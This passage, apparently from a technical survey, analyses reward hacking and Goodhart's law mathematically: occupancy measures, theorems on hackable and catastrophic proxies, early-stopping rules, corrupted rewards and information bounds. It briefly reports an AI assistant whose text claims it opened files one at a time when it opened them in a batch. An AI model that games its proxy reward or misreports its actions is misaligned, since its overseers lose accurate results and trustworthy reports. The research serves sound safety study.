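At a bonus rate of 3, the surplus is −1.5, so employer and employee together are worse off than with no bonus. The surplus is negative because the employee works so hard that his last units of effort cost more than they produce. This is not Goodhart's law, since the goal is 3, its highest value in the table. A perfect measure, w = (1, 1), has the same problem. At a rate of 3, it gives effort of (3, 3), a goal of 6, a cost of 9 and a surplus of −3. A better measure wouldn't prevent the loss, which comes from paying too much for effort.

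What the distorted measure costs the employer is the difference between a surplus of 1 and a surplus of 0.5 when each bonus rate is at its best. At the same cost of effort, the employee produces 71% of the goal that he would produce with perfect direction, and 0.71 is the cosine of 45 degrees. The cosine does the same job here as the correlation between goal and proxy did for normally distributed scores. (Researchers have also used angles to compare reward functions for sequences of decisions.)

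In this model G = b(g·w), so the goal changes linearly with the bonus. It rises if the angle between g and w is less than 90 degrees and falls if the angle is more, but it can never rise first and fall later. The tasks don't compete, because effort on one has no effect on the cost of the other.

Budde drops that assumption and finds that the relevant angle is then between the efforts that the measure brings about and the best efforts, suitably adjusted for cost, rather than between the weights. In his example, only the first task matters, the measure weights both equally, and each task makes the other easier. By Baker's index, the measure achieves half of the achievable surplus, but the true share is three-quarters. (Budde's printed formula for this share has a matrix where it needs the inverse, though his figure of three-quarters is right.) If the employee is risk-averse enough, the employer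 does better with this distorted measure than with a perfectly aligned one that has the same signal-to-noise ratio by the usual definition.

When tasks compete for effort, a measure can be much worse than the angle between the weights suggests. Suppose the second task is worth twice as much as the first, the measure includes only the first, and each extra unit of effort on the first displaces 0.9 units on the second. The angle is 63 degrees, so by Baker's criterion the measure is poor but still useful. But each extra unit of effort on the first task adds 1 to the goal and displaces work on the second task worth 1.8. Any bonus therefore lowers the goal, and a larger bonus lowers it further until the employee has stopped working on the second task.

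## Reward functions for sequences of decisions

An employee in Baker's model chooses his efforts once, but many agents make a sequence of decisions, each of which changes what they can do next, as in the simulation of diabetes treatment. Researchers model such problems as Markov decision processes, and most of their theorems about proxies rest on the fact that an agent's expected total reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state.

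### Occupancy measures

A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability of reaching each next state from the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to every pair of state s and action a. Let g(s, a) be the goal's reward function and m(s, a) the proxy's. A reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as one now, where γ is less than 1. G and M are the expected discounted totals of g and m under a policy.

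The occupancy measure of a policy records how often it takes each action in each state, with the same discounting:

η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ P(state s and action a at step t)

To get the expected total, multiply each reward by its occupancy and add up:

G = Σ g(s, a) η(s, a)

Suppose a lab uses its equipment whenever it works, the equipment breaks after a year's use, and a repair takes a year. If the equipment works at the start and γ = 0.9, the occupancy is 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 5.26 for using it and 4.74 for repairing it. If a year of use is worth 2 and a year of repair is worth −1, the policy is worth 5.26 × 2 − 4.74 = 5.79.

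With finitely many states and actions, the occupancy measures of all policies form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) proves that this polytope consists of the weighted averages of the occupancy measures of deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. Every reward function therefore has a best policy whose occupancy measure is at a corner, though other policies may tie with it.

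With a single decision, the occupancy measure is the probability of each action. Suppose the fund head can give one grant, to project A, B or C. Her policies form a triangle, with "always A", "always B" and "always C" at the corners.

### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

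M(π′) > M(π) and G(π′) < G(π)

A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the goal. (The conference version of the paper is titled *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*.) A proxy is never hackable if it is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value, or equivalent, meaning that it ranks all policies exactly as the goal does. The question is whether any other proxies are unhackable.

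Suppose projects A, B and C are really worth 3, 2 and 0, and the fund head's measure gives them 3, 3 and 0. If she must choose a single project, the proxy is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse project above a better one, although it scores A and B equally. If she may also choose by lottery, the proxy is hackable. A lottery that gives A a 90% chance and C a 10% chance scores 2.7 on both the goal and the proxy. Switching from that lottery to always choosing B raises the proxy to 3 but lowers the goal to 2.

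Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. If a set of policies contains an open set (some policy along with every policy sufficiently close to it), then any proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the goal on that set is hackable.

The geometric reason is short. Treat g and m as arrows in the space of occupancy measures, and drop the part of each that no change of policy can affect. Scale both to length 1, and let θ be the angle between them. If they point the same way, the proxy is equivalent to the goal. If not, take the direction v = g − m. Then

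g · v = 1 − cos θ > 0 and m · v = cos θ − 1 < 0

so a move along v raises the goal and lowers the proxy, and the reverse move does the opposite. From a policy inside an open set, there is room for a small step either way. (The full proof also has to show that small changes of policy can move the occupancy measure in every available direction.)

The theorem also applies to two sets of policies that a good training method might produce: those that score within a small distance of the best, and those that choose one action in each state with a probability of at least, say, 99%. Both sets contain an open set, so considering only the policies in either one does not rule out hacking.

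Skalse and colleagues write in their abstract that when all random policies are allowed, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one is constant. The abstract omits equivalent proxies such as m = 2g, which their theorem allows. Karwowski and colleagues summarise the result as saying that no non-trivial proxy can be guaranteed to be unhackable, which also omits the case of finite sets of policies.

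### When only some policies are possible

For a finite set of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that every goal has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. One can find such a proxy by gradually changing the goal's reward function into its negative. This reverses the ranking of the policies, but any two policies must tie before they swap places. At the first tie, the reward function gives two policies the same value without having reversed the order of any pair. In the example with three projects, raising the value of B from 2 gives the first tie at (3, 3, 0), which is the proxy above.

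The theorem as printed needs one more condition. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that it fails if the occupancy measures of all the policies lie on one line, because a proxy that ties one pair of policies then ties every pair and is trivial. The occupancy measures of only two policies always lie on one line. A proxy can only rank the two correctly, reverse them or tie them, so no proxy of the kind described in the theorem exists.

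A cleaning robot illustrates how much such a proxy can leave out. The robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are instead worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that weights them equally is unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3, that proxy scores cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) above cleaning the kitchen alone. Whether an omission is safe therefore depends on the rooms' values, and Skalse and colleagues found no simple rule for it.

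Even the safe omissions are safe only if the robot has no random policies. If it can follow a policy that cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and otherwise cleans nothing, the proxy that omits the kitchen gives that policy 0.5. The same proxy gives 0 to cleaning only the kitchen, which is worth twice as much to the owner as the random policy.

Whether a proxy is unhackable therefore depends on which policies the claim covers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired proxy is unhackable when a reference policy is compared with the policy that is best under the proxy. This rules out net harm if training reaches that policy, but it doesn't cover the policies that training passes through on the way.

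### Hackable does not mean harmful

A proxy is hackable under this definition if a harmful change exists, but optimisation may never make that change. Suppose the fund head starts by giving each project a one-in-three chance, and her measure is again (3, 3, 0). The goal starts at 1.67. Moving in the direction that raises the proxy fastest takes probability from C and divides it equally between A and B, so the goal rises steadily to 2.5. Optimising this hackable proxy can't leave her worse off than at the start, because even "always B" gives her 2.

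The definition is also symmetric, so a proxy counts as hackable if some policy scores low on it but serves the goal very well. Skalse and colleagues admit that this is a weakness, since a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change. The size of the harm also doesn't affect whether a proxy counts as hackable.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" acknowledges that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", but later says that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". That conclusion doesn't follow from hackability, because the paper's theorem shows only that a proxy that isn't equivalent to the goal can't be safe for every possible change of policy. Whether a particular way of optimising the proxy is safe depends on the sequence of policies the optimiser goes through.

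### Why the goal can rise and then fall

Karwowski and colleagues study that path assuming steepest ascent, in which the policy always moves in the available direction that raises the proxy fastest. Inside the polytope, this is the direction of m, and the goal also rises if the angle between g and m is less than 90 degrees. When the path reaches a face of the polytope, it has to turn and follow the face in the direction closest to m, which may lower the goal.

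Keep the projects' true values at 3, 2 and 0, but let the measure now give them 2, 3 and 0:

| Stage | Chance of A, B, C | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Path meets the edge | 0.40, 0.60, 0 | 2.60 | 2.40 |
| End | 0, 1, 0 | 3 | 2 |

At first, ascent mostly moves probability from C to B, which is good by both standards. When C's chance reaches zero, the only way to raise the proxy further is to take probability from A and give it to B, and the goal falls. This is a reversal without net harm. (With the KL penalty used for chatbots, the path cuts the corner, and the goal peaks at 2.19 before it falls towards 2.)

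The angle between goal and proxy in the example is 38 degrees. The goal can fall along a face only if this angle is larger than the angle between m and the perpendicular to the face, which is 19 degrees here. A smaller angle between goal and proxy therefore makes a fall less likely. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the proxy rises more and more slowly per unit of distance along the path. The path therefore runs along faces that are closer and closer to perpendicular to m, which is why the danger of a fall grows with more optimisation.

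Baker also used an angle between goal and measure, but his model set no boundary on the employee's choices, so the goal's value could only either rise throughout or fall throughout.

### How often it happens

Karwowski and colleagues measure the effect with the normalised drop height. They scale the goal so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1, then subtract the goal's final value from its highest value during optimisation. In the example, the drop height is (2.4 − 2)/3, or about 0.13. It is also positive if the goal falls from the outset, although they describe it as positive only when the goal first rises and then falls.

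They tested four kinds of small artificial world: grids the agent has to cross, grids with a cliff along one side, networks of up to 512 states with random transitions, and branching trees. In each, they drew two random reward functions, used one as the goal, and made ten proxies by blending in more and more of the other. They then trained policies on each proxy under increasing optimization pressure, using two methods that roughly follow steepest ascent.

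Performance on the goal dropped in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Nearly all of these proxies must have been hackable when stochastic policies are allowed, because a blend of two random reward functions almost never ranks all policies in the same order as one of them does. Yet in about four cases out of five, performance on the goal was at its highest when optimisation ended.

The drop was larger for proxies further from the goal and for agents that gave more weight to the future. With closer proxies, the peak came later. The number of states made no significant difference, which is some evidence that the effect doesn't disappear in larger worlds, though all the worlds tested were tiny. The 19.3% figure depends on how the experimenters sampled the worlds and blended the proxies, so it isn't an estimate for any real system.

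### When to stop

If the fund head knows that the angle between goal and proxy is at most θ, she can stop before any such goal could fall. The rule of Karwowski and colleagues is to stop at policy A, before a step to policy B, if

(M_B − M_A) / ‖η_B − η_A‖ < ‖m‖ sin θ

The left side is how fast the proxy rises per unit of distance. Dividing it by the length of m gives the cosine of the angle between m and the step. A goal that is θ away from m on the far side has that angle plus θ between it and the step, and it falls if the sum exceeds 90 degrees. This happens exactly when the cosine is less than sin θ. (The paper states the theorem for angles up to 180 degrees, but it holds only up to 90. At 180 degrees the goal could be −m, which falls whenever the proxy rises, though sin θ is zero. The printed pseudocode also has the inequality the wrong way round.)

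In the example, the proxy rises at a rate of 2.16 until the path meets the edge and at 0.71 after that. The threshold is 1.34, so the rule stops at the edge, where the goal peaks.

As long as θ is large enough, performance on every possible goal never falls before the stopping point. Karwowski and colleagues also claim that this point gives the best worst-case performance on the path. This holds in the example but can fail when the path has already turned once, at least if gains are measured from the starting policy. The goal on which performance would fall at the next step isn't always the one that has gained least so far, so a little more optimisation can improve the worst case.

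However, the rule often stops too soon. Suppose the projects were really worth 0.14, 2.71 and 0. The angle between goal and proxy would still be 38 degrees, so the rule would stop at the same point, with the goal at 1.69. Continuing to "always B" would have raised the goal to 2.71.

In the experiments, the rule prevented the drop every time, but it cost a good deal of the goal:

| World | Average share of the goal lost by stopping early |
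|---|---|
| Random networks | 10% |
| Trees | 20–21% |
| Grids | 29–31% |
| Grids with rewards along a path | 41% |
| Grids with a cliff | 44% |

For random networks, the median loss was only about 0.1%, so a minority of cases account for most of the average. The losses were smaller when θ was small. The experimenters could calculate θ because they had written the goal themselves, but a developer would have to estimate it, and the guarantee no longer holds if the estimate is too low.

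Karwowski and colleagues suggest another use of the rule for someone who can get better information about the goal. Each time the rule calls for stopping, that person gets a more accurate proxy, which reduces the angle θ, and continues. They prove that this reaches the best policy if θ shrinks to zero. They also describe how to look for the policy that does best against the worst goal within θ of the proxy, without following any path. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) does something similar for proxies whose correlation with the goal is known.

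### Rewarding the means

Engineers often learn a reward function from data, but a small average error does not guarantee that the learned function is safe to optimise. Suppose one in 10,000 of the fund head's records concerns C and the rest concern A and B. An estimate that is correct about A and B but gives C a value of 10 instead of 0 is wrong by only 0.001 on average. Someone who maximises this estimate picks C every time and gets 0 instead of 3.

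That error comes from sparse data. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes one that more data doesn't fix. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that learns from her choices can easily mistake eating vegetables, a means to health, for something she values in itself.

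In their example, an agent moves between three states. It spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0 per step. From there it can try to reach an instrumental state, where the reward is −1 per step. From the instrumental state it can go directly to a terminal state, which has a large reward, and it then returns to the common state. Suppose the terminal reward is 20 and each attempt to leave the common state succeeds with probability 0.01. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average and gives a total reward of 19, or about 0.19 per step, which is the highest average the agent can achieve.

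Now let the proxy be right about everything except the instrumental state, which it rewards with 1 instead of −1. The agent has two main options:

| Policy | Proxy per step | Goal per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep cycling | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Stay in the instrumental state | 1 | −1 |

An agent that maximises the proxy will stay in the instrumental state forever, and no policy scores lower on the goal. Any proxy reward above 0.2 for that state has the same effect. The proxy is very close to the goal by the usual standard, since the angle between them over the three states is only 5 degrees. It still causes this much harm because the agent can visit the terminal state at most once in 102 steps. This makes the polytope extremely flat on that side, so a slight change in the reward function's direction moves the best policy from one end of the polytope to the other.

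Marklund and colleagues call it conflation when the proxy mixes the true reward of a state with its value, meaning the rewards one can expect from there on:

m = (1 − β) g + β V

up to a change of scale and a constant. With the numbers above, a β of just over 6% is enough to keep the agent in the instrumental state. Their Theorem 1 states that for any β above zero, however small, the same thing happens if the terminal reward is large enough and the common state hard enough to leave.

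A learned reward function can contain V because people choosing between two short pieces of behaviour also consider where each one leads, while common methods assume that they compare only the rewards within each. Theorem 2 shows that if people compare single moves from the same state by reward plus future value, then with unlimited data such a method learns V itself, apart from a constant. By Theorem 3, an agent in the three-state example that maximises this learned reward always gets −1 per step if the terminal reward exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), where ε is the chance of leaving the common state. For ε = 0.01 this threshold is about 1.01, so the proxy fails in practically every case where the cycle is worth making.

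These theorems about harm apply only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general theorem to future work. They expect harm where a high-reward state is hard to revisit and a low-reward state that leads to it is easy to remain in. Both conditions seem fairly common, but the definition of conflation is strict, and they doubt that real learned rewards satisfy it exactly.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one can assign a value to each state and reward the agent for changes in that value without affecting the ranking of policies (up to details about discounting and the starting state). The agent then earns a bonus when it enters the instrumental state, loses it when it returns to the common state, and gets nothing extra for waiting. The three-state proxy goes wrong because it rewards the agent for being in the instrumental state. Skalse and colleagues use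 the 1999 result in one of their proofs.

### Wrong models of the world

An agent can also have the right reward function but the wrong beliefs about what its actions lead to. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the definition of hackability to this case. Two models of how the world responds to actions are exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The proof by Skalse and colleagues doesn't apply here, because G is linear in the reward function but not in the transition probabilities. A proof based on how G changes with the policy shows that the same result holds. On any set of policies that contains an open set, two models are exploitable unless one is trivial or they rank all policies alike. As with hackability, this shows only that a bad change of policy exists.

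Restricting the policies to a finite set helps less here than it did for reward functions. In one example with three policies, every possible model of the world produces the same ranking, so no safe model with a different ranking exists.

The paper's more practical result allows small disagreements. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let δ be the largest gap between the two models' probabilities for what happens next (their total variation distance). The models can't disagree about any two policies by more than ε in both directions if the horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

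( 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ) / 2

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Making the model ten times as accurate extends it only to about 33, because for small δ the horizon grows like 1/√δ. The paper shows that any longer horizon is unsafe for some pair of models with the same δ, by giving a two-state example that reaches the limit exactly.

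## Worst-case proxies and the information a safe proxy needs

A proxy is hackable if at least one harmful change of policy exists. Some theorems similarly show that for any way an agent behaves, there may be a world in which it does badly, or that any test for proxies may fail to exclude a disastrous one. By contrast, a theorem from 2026 covers every proxy that contains too little information about the goal.

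### When any reward may be false

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied agents whose reward signal may be wrong, such as a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward. In their model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function determines which reward the agent observes there. An agent's regret is how much more true reward it could have collected if it had known which world it was in.

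Theorem 11 assumes that the agent can't rule out any true reward function or any corruption function. Under this assumption, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest worst-case regret of any policy.

The proof pairs any world with a mirror image, which replaces each true reward r with 1 − r and adjusts the corruption so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same in both. If it collects a total true reward of g over t steps in the first world, it collects t − g in the mirror world. If h and l are the highest and lowest totals possible in the first world, the agent's regret is h − g there and (t − l) − (t − g) = g − l in the mirror world. These regrets add up to h − l, so the larger is at least (h − l)/2.

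Suppose the fund head gives her whole budget each year to field A or field B. According to the reports, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, but these values may be swapped. If she always funds A, she may lose 1 every year. Tossing a coin limits her expected loss to 0.5 a year whether or not the values are swapped, and no other policy has a better worst case.

Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, because if any corruption is possible, the observed reward has no connection to the true one. The result also doesn't show that optimising the observed reward does harm. If every world is as likely as its mirror image, all policies do equally well on average, including those that optimise the observed reward.

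Limiting the corruption does not guarantee low regret. Suppose at most two states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and good states are common (for any δ, at most a share δ of the states that might be corrupt are worth less than δ). Theorem 16 shows that two natural agents can still have a regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With n = 100, that is 0.99. One agent maximises the observed reward. The other treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones, visits every state, and settles in the one it thinks best. But the same observations are also consistent with a world in which that state is the worst and the state that looked worst is worth 1. An agent that picked one of the n states at random and stayed there would average a reward of at least 0.5, so its worst case is better than that of either agent.

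The problem can be solved with what Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about a state's reward from other states. In the usual set-up it observes a state's reward only while in that state, so it has no evidence against a falsely high reward in a corrupt state. Suppose instead that at most q states give false information, and that the agent can observe every state either from a state known to be reliable or from more than 2q different states. Then it can learn all the true rewards in a finite expected time, by majority vote where necessary (Theorem 19), and an agent that uses the evidence properly has a regret per step that tends to zero (Theorem 20). If at most two of the fund head's referees are unreliable, reports from five referees on each field are enough, because at least three will be accurate.

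This works only if the errors depend on who is reporting. If every referee overrates fashionable topics, the majority is wrong too. Everitt and colleagues consider the assumption natural for faulty sensors but expect irrational human behaviour to need a different assumption.

Shin's theorem about AI assistants relies on a similar ambiguity. An assistant's text can be the same whether it opens the files one at a time, as promised, or all in one batch, and nine human raters who saw only the text could not reliably tell which had happened. A second theorem limits what an auditor can recover from the text alone. Here too the remedy is another source of information, namely the log of the assistant's actions. (Another impossibility result from 2026, in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, concerns agents who choose what to report to someone who scores them.)

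### A disastrous proxy that passes the test

Everitt and colleagues fix the agent and look for a bad world. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* fixes the goal and looks for a bad proxy. A state of the world is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, and both G and M are continuous functions that range from 0 to 1. Researchers accept a proxy if, for a state x drawn at random from some sampling distribution,

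P( |M(x) − G(x)| > α ) < β

The probability that the proxy M is wrong by more than α must be below β. A proxy is catastrophic if the average value of the goal tends to its minimum as optimisation gets stronger, for every starting distribution and every optimiser. An optimiser is any process that starts from that distribution, never lowers the average of M as its power grows, and in the limit concentrates on the states where M is highest.

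By Theorem 5.1, a catastrophic proxy passes the test for every such G and every α and β between 0 and 1.

The proof constructs such a proxy. Let the state be a single number x between 0 and 1, let G(x) = x, and let researchers sample x uniformly, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.01. M equals G clipped to the range 0.05 to 0.95, except in two places. It has a narrow spike at the worst state, where it falls from 1 at x = 0 to 0.05 at x = 0.003. M also has to reach 0 somewhere, so it has a dip to 0 at x = 0.5 that extends 0.003 on each side. M and G differ by more than 0.1 only inside the spike and the dip, which together cover less than 1% of the states. The proxy therefore passes, but its only maximum is at x = 0, where the goal is lowest. A smaller β requires only a narrower spike and dip.

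This is what happens to someone who draws n states at random and takes the one with the highest M (choosing at random between ties):

| States drawn | Average goal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.00 |

The proxy works very well with a hundred draws but fails disastrously with a hundred thousand. The theorem concerns only the limit, so it gives no estimate of how much optimisation is needed to find the spike. An optimiser that climbed in small steps from x = 0.8 would stop at 0.95 and miss the spike, but the definition excludes such optimisers.

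The theorem proves only that a catastrophic proxy exists. According to the paper, the construction is "not particularly natural", and most natural proxies would probably serve people well if the test is strict.

### Where a test can rule out catastrophe

The same paper has more encouraging results for finite worlds. Suppose there are N states and the test limits the share of states in which M differs from G at all. If no state has the top value of 1, one error is enough for a catastrophe, because the proxy can give the worst state a 1. If k states have the top value (and G takes at least three different values), a catastrophic proxy must give the wrong value for all of them and for at least one other state. With 1,000 states of which 100 are perfect, a test that allows at most 100 errors therefore rules out a catastrophic proxy. A proxy that passes this test can still give the worst state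 a 1 while scoring the perfect states correctly, and the result then depends on how the optimiser breaks ties.

Another result covers proxies that include everything people value but weigh it wrongly, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied proxies that leave something out. If the possible states are bounded, optimizing some proxy of this kind is guaranteed to bring the goal's value down to η or lower exactly when some Pareto optimal state is worth η or less.

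The lab in the earlier example divides £2 million between experiments and checking, with G = s₁ + s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the logarithms of the two budgets in millions of pounds. Here s₁ and s₂ each have a floor of −5, and the measure is M = w·s₁ + s₂, so the correct weight w is 1.

| Weight on experiments w | Checking budget | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 million | 0 |
| 2 | £667,000 | −0.12 |
| 10 | £182,000 | −1.11 |
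| 300 | £6,700 | −4.31 |

At a weight of 300, the measure does as much damage as one that omits checking. No weight gives a worse result, because −4.31 is the lowest value of any Pareto optimal state, although the lab could reach −10 by cutting both budgets to their floors. As the theorem states, including every attribute isn't sufficient for safety, but a moderate error in the weight does little harm in this example.

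### How many bits a safe proxy needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer must communicate about the goal before a very capable system can safely optimise the proxy. They write that their result "formalizes Goodhart's Law".

In their model, G and M assign values to outcomes, and an outcome is a whole history of future observations. The designer fixes M first. The system then learns exactly how the world works and picks the policy with the highest expected M.

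Two baselines define failure. The value of an uninformed policy is the highest average goal that a policy can achieve if it contains no information about the goal or the world. The value of optimising an uninformed reward is the average goal when a system that knows the world perfectly maximises a reward function unrelated to the goal or the world. (There may be many such functions, and the definition uses the best.)

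Pursuing a random reward can be much worse than following a random policy. Suppose a system has 10,000 policies, of which 9,000 leave the world as it is, an outcome worth 1. The other 1,000 each lead to a different outcome worth 0. A random policy is worth 0.9 on average. But a system that scores the 1,001 outcomes at random and pursues the top-scoring one has a 1 in 1,001 chance of leaving the world as it is, so its expected value is about 0.001. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, a humanoid robot with random controls falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot that pursued a random reward might rearrange the whole world.

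They call a result catastrophic if the average goal is below a threshold v, which can be any value above the lower baseline, up to and including the higher one. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which a system that knows the world can bring it about, averaged over the possible worlds. Let p be the highest attainability of any outcome.

Theorem 1 assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that what the system can bring about is independent of the goal. If the average goal is at least v, then

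I(G; M) ≥ (1/p) · [ v log(v/u) + (1 − v) log((1 − v)/(1 − u)) ]

The left side is the mutual information, the average number of bits M reveals about G. Logarithms are to base 2. If a designer builds M from a fixed-length message, the message must be at least that many bits long. On the right, u is the value of optimising an uninformed reward plus half the standard deviation of the result. The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence between a coin with probability v of landing heads and one with probability u.

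### A proof with filing cabinets

In the paper's simplest case, each outcome is worth either 1 or 0. Suppose the fund head has a million filing cabinets, each with an endless supply of papers, and a share u of the papers in each cabinet are sound. Only one cabinet, picked at random, will open. She has to rank all the papers before she learns which one it is, and then gets the highest-ranked paper in it. So each paper is attainable with probability p = 1/1,000,000.

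Let vᵢ be the chance that the top-ranked paper in cabinet i is sound. If her ranking contains no information about that cabinet, vᵢ equals u. The information in her pick is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of pick and papers and the distribution they would have if they were independent. Recording only whether the pick is sound can't increase this divergence, so she needs at least KL(vᵢ ‖ u) bits about cabinet i, where KL(v ‖ u) is the expression in square brackets.

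Because the papers are independent, information about one cabinet is no help with another, and the requirements add up. The divergence is convex, so for a given average v the total is smallest when every vᵢ equals v. That total is (1/p) · KL(v ‖ u), which is the theorem's bound. (In this case u is just the share of sound papers, without the standard deviation.)

### How extreme the inputs have to be

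With a threshold of 0.5, a u of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, the divergence is 2.33 bits and the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 0.3 megabytes. This is close to what suffices in the cabinet example, where naming the first sound paper in half of the cabinets takes about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, and gets the fund head a sound paper half the time.

If the designer learns about the goal only from comparisons between two options, each answer provides at most one bit, so she would need at least 2.3 million comparisons. That is about eight times the largest set that Aouad and colleagues used, and collecting it would be expensive but possible.

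| Highest attainability | Bound for u = 0.01 | Bound for u = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.3 megabytes | 1.1 megabytes |
| One in a billion | 0.3 gigabytes | 1.1 gigabytes |
| One in a trillion | 0.3 terabytes | 1.1 terabytes |
| One in a billion billion | 290,000 terabytes | 1.1 million terabytes |

Making u ten thousand times smaller multiplies the bound by only about four, while the bound grows in proportion to 1/p. For these values of u, the bound becomes prohibitive only when the most attainable outcome has a probability well below one in a trillion.

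Marklund and colleagues reach a much larger figure for a coding agent. They suppose that one outcome takes terabytes to specify and that the designer must list millions or billions of them in case most are unattainable. But by their own interpretation, the divergence reflects the bits needed to find some safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to describe one fully. For the divergence to reach a terabyte at v = 0.5, u would need nearly five trillion zeros after the decimal point. A value that small might be right if every conceivable string of data counts as an outcome, since almost all such strings are noise. A designer could exclude noise in one sentence, but the theorem doesn't allow for this because it treats all outcomes as unrelated.

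The bound also depends on the most attainable outcome. If the system can reliably bring about even one outcome, p is close to 1 and the bound drops to about two bits. In the example with 10,000 policies, the designer only has to rank the unchanged world first, which takes about 10 bits. Marklund and colleagues avoid this by treating every detailed history as a separate outcome, so "leave things as they are" covers a vast number of outcomes, each very unlikely. The designer then needs a way to refer to all of them at once.

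### Outcomes that resemble each other

Independence rules this out. Under Theorem 1, learning that one history is good gives no evidence about whether another is good, even if the two differ by only a single line in a log file. In effect, the assumption is that G has no short description. If the designer knew that G was one of 1,000 possible rules, 10 bits would identify it, regardless of the attainability.

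Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and partly relax the assumption in Theorem 2. They divide the outcomes into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same value, and values are independent across groups. The bound is the same except that p is now the highest attainability of any group, where a group's attainability is the probability that the system can bring about at least one of its outcomes. They argue that this rarely helps, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. If all the outcomes in a group are attainable in exactly the same worlds, the group is no more attainable than any one of them.

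But that is the least favourable case. Suppose instead that each outcome is attainable with a probability of one in a million, independently of the others in its group:

| Outcomes per group | Attainability of the group | Bound in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One in a million | 2.3 million |
| 1,000 | One in 1,000 | 2,300 |
| 1 million | 0.63 | 3.7 |

"Leave things as they are" probably resembles the last row, since some history that fits this description is available in nearly every world. The threshold is never higher than the value of an uninformed policy, so a system that does no harm and no good is already safe by this definition. It is harder to describe a class of useful outcomes that is nearly always attainable.

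The claim to have formalised Goodhart's law also needs qualifying. Marklund and colleagues quote Strathern's wording, but their theorem is about net harm and does not require the proxy to have been a good measure beforehand. If v is the value of an uninformed policy, any proxy with too little information leaves the designer worse off on average than that policy would.

### What a limited optimiser can gain

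A proxy with very little information can still be useful if the system doesn't optimise it too hard. Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call "Goldilocks' Law", assumes finitely many policies and outcomes, a base policy that draws at random from the best uninformed policies, and a KL penalty that keeps the system close to that base policy. It also assumes that some of the best uninformed policies may turn out better than others. Under these assumptions, for any positive number of bits, however small, there is a proxy with at most that much information that, when optimised at a suitable strength, achieves a higher average goal value than an uninformed policy.

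The proof uses M = ηG plus independent normal noise. A small enough η makes the information as small as required. As the penalty relaxes from a very high level, the average goal at first rises at a positive rate, equal to η times the average variance of the goal among the starting policies. The gain may be tiny, though, and the theorem gives the designer no rule for when to stop.

Marklund and colleagues also suggest updating the proxy while the system operates, which their model doesn't allow. In the cabinet example, if the fund head can wait until a cabinet opens, she needs information about only that one, and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 bits.

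### Some proxy or a typical proxy

Theorem 5.1 of "Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment" shows that a catastrophic proxy exists, while Theorem 1 of Marklund and colleagues applies to every proxy with too little information, and its result is an average over possible goals and worlds. Theorem 1 is much closer to what a developer wants to know, but it depends on the assumptions about independence and attainability.

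Saying whether a typical proxy is dangerous requires a probability distribution over the proxies that training produces. "Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment" leaves the choice of distribution open. It suggests one that favours simple proxies, but notes that the probability of any given proxy would then depend on which abstract computer is used to define simplicity.

The answer can differ greatly between models that look alike. Suppose 1,000 options have qualities 0, 0.001, 0.002, ..., 0.999, and the proxy scores all of them correctly except one, picked at random, whose score is a random number between 0 and 1. The proxy is catastrophic, ranking the worst option first, only if the wrong score falls on that option and exceeds 0.999, which has a chance of about one in a million. On average, the top-scoring option has a quality of 0.9985.

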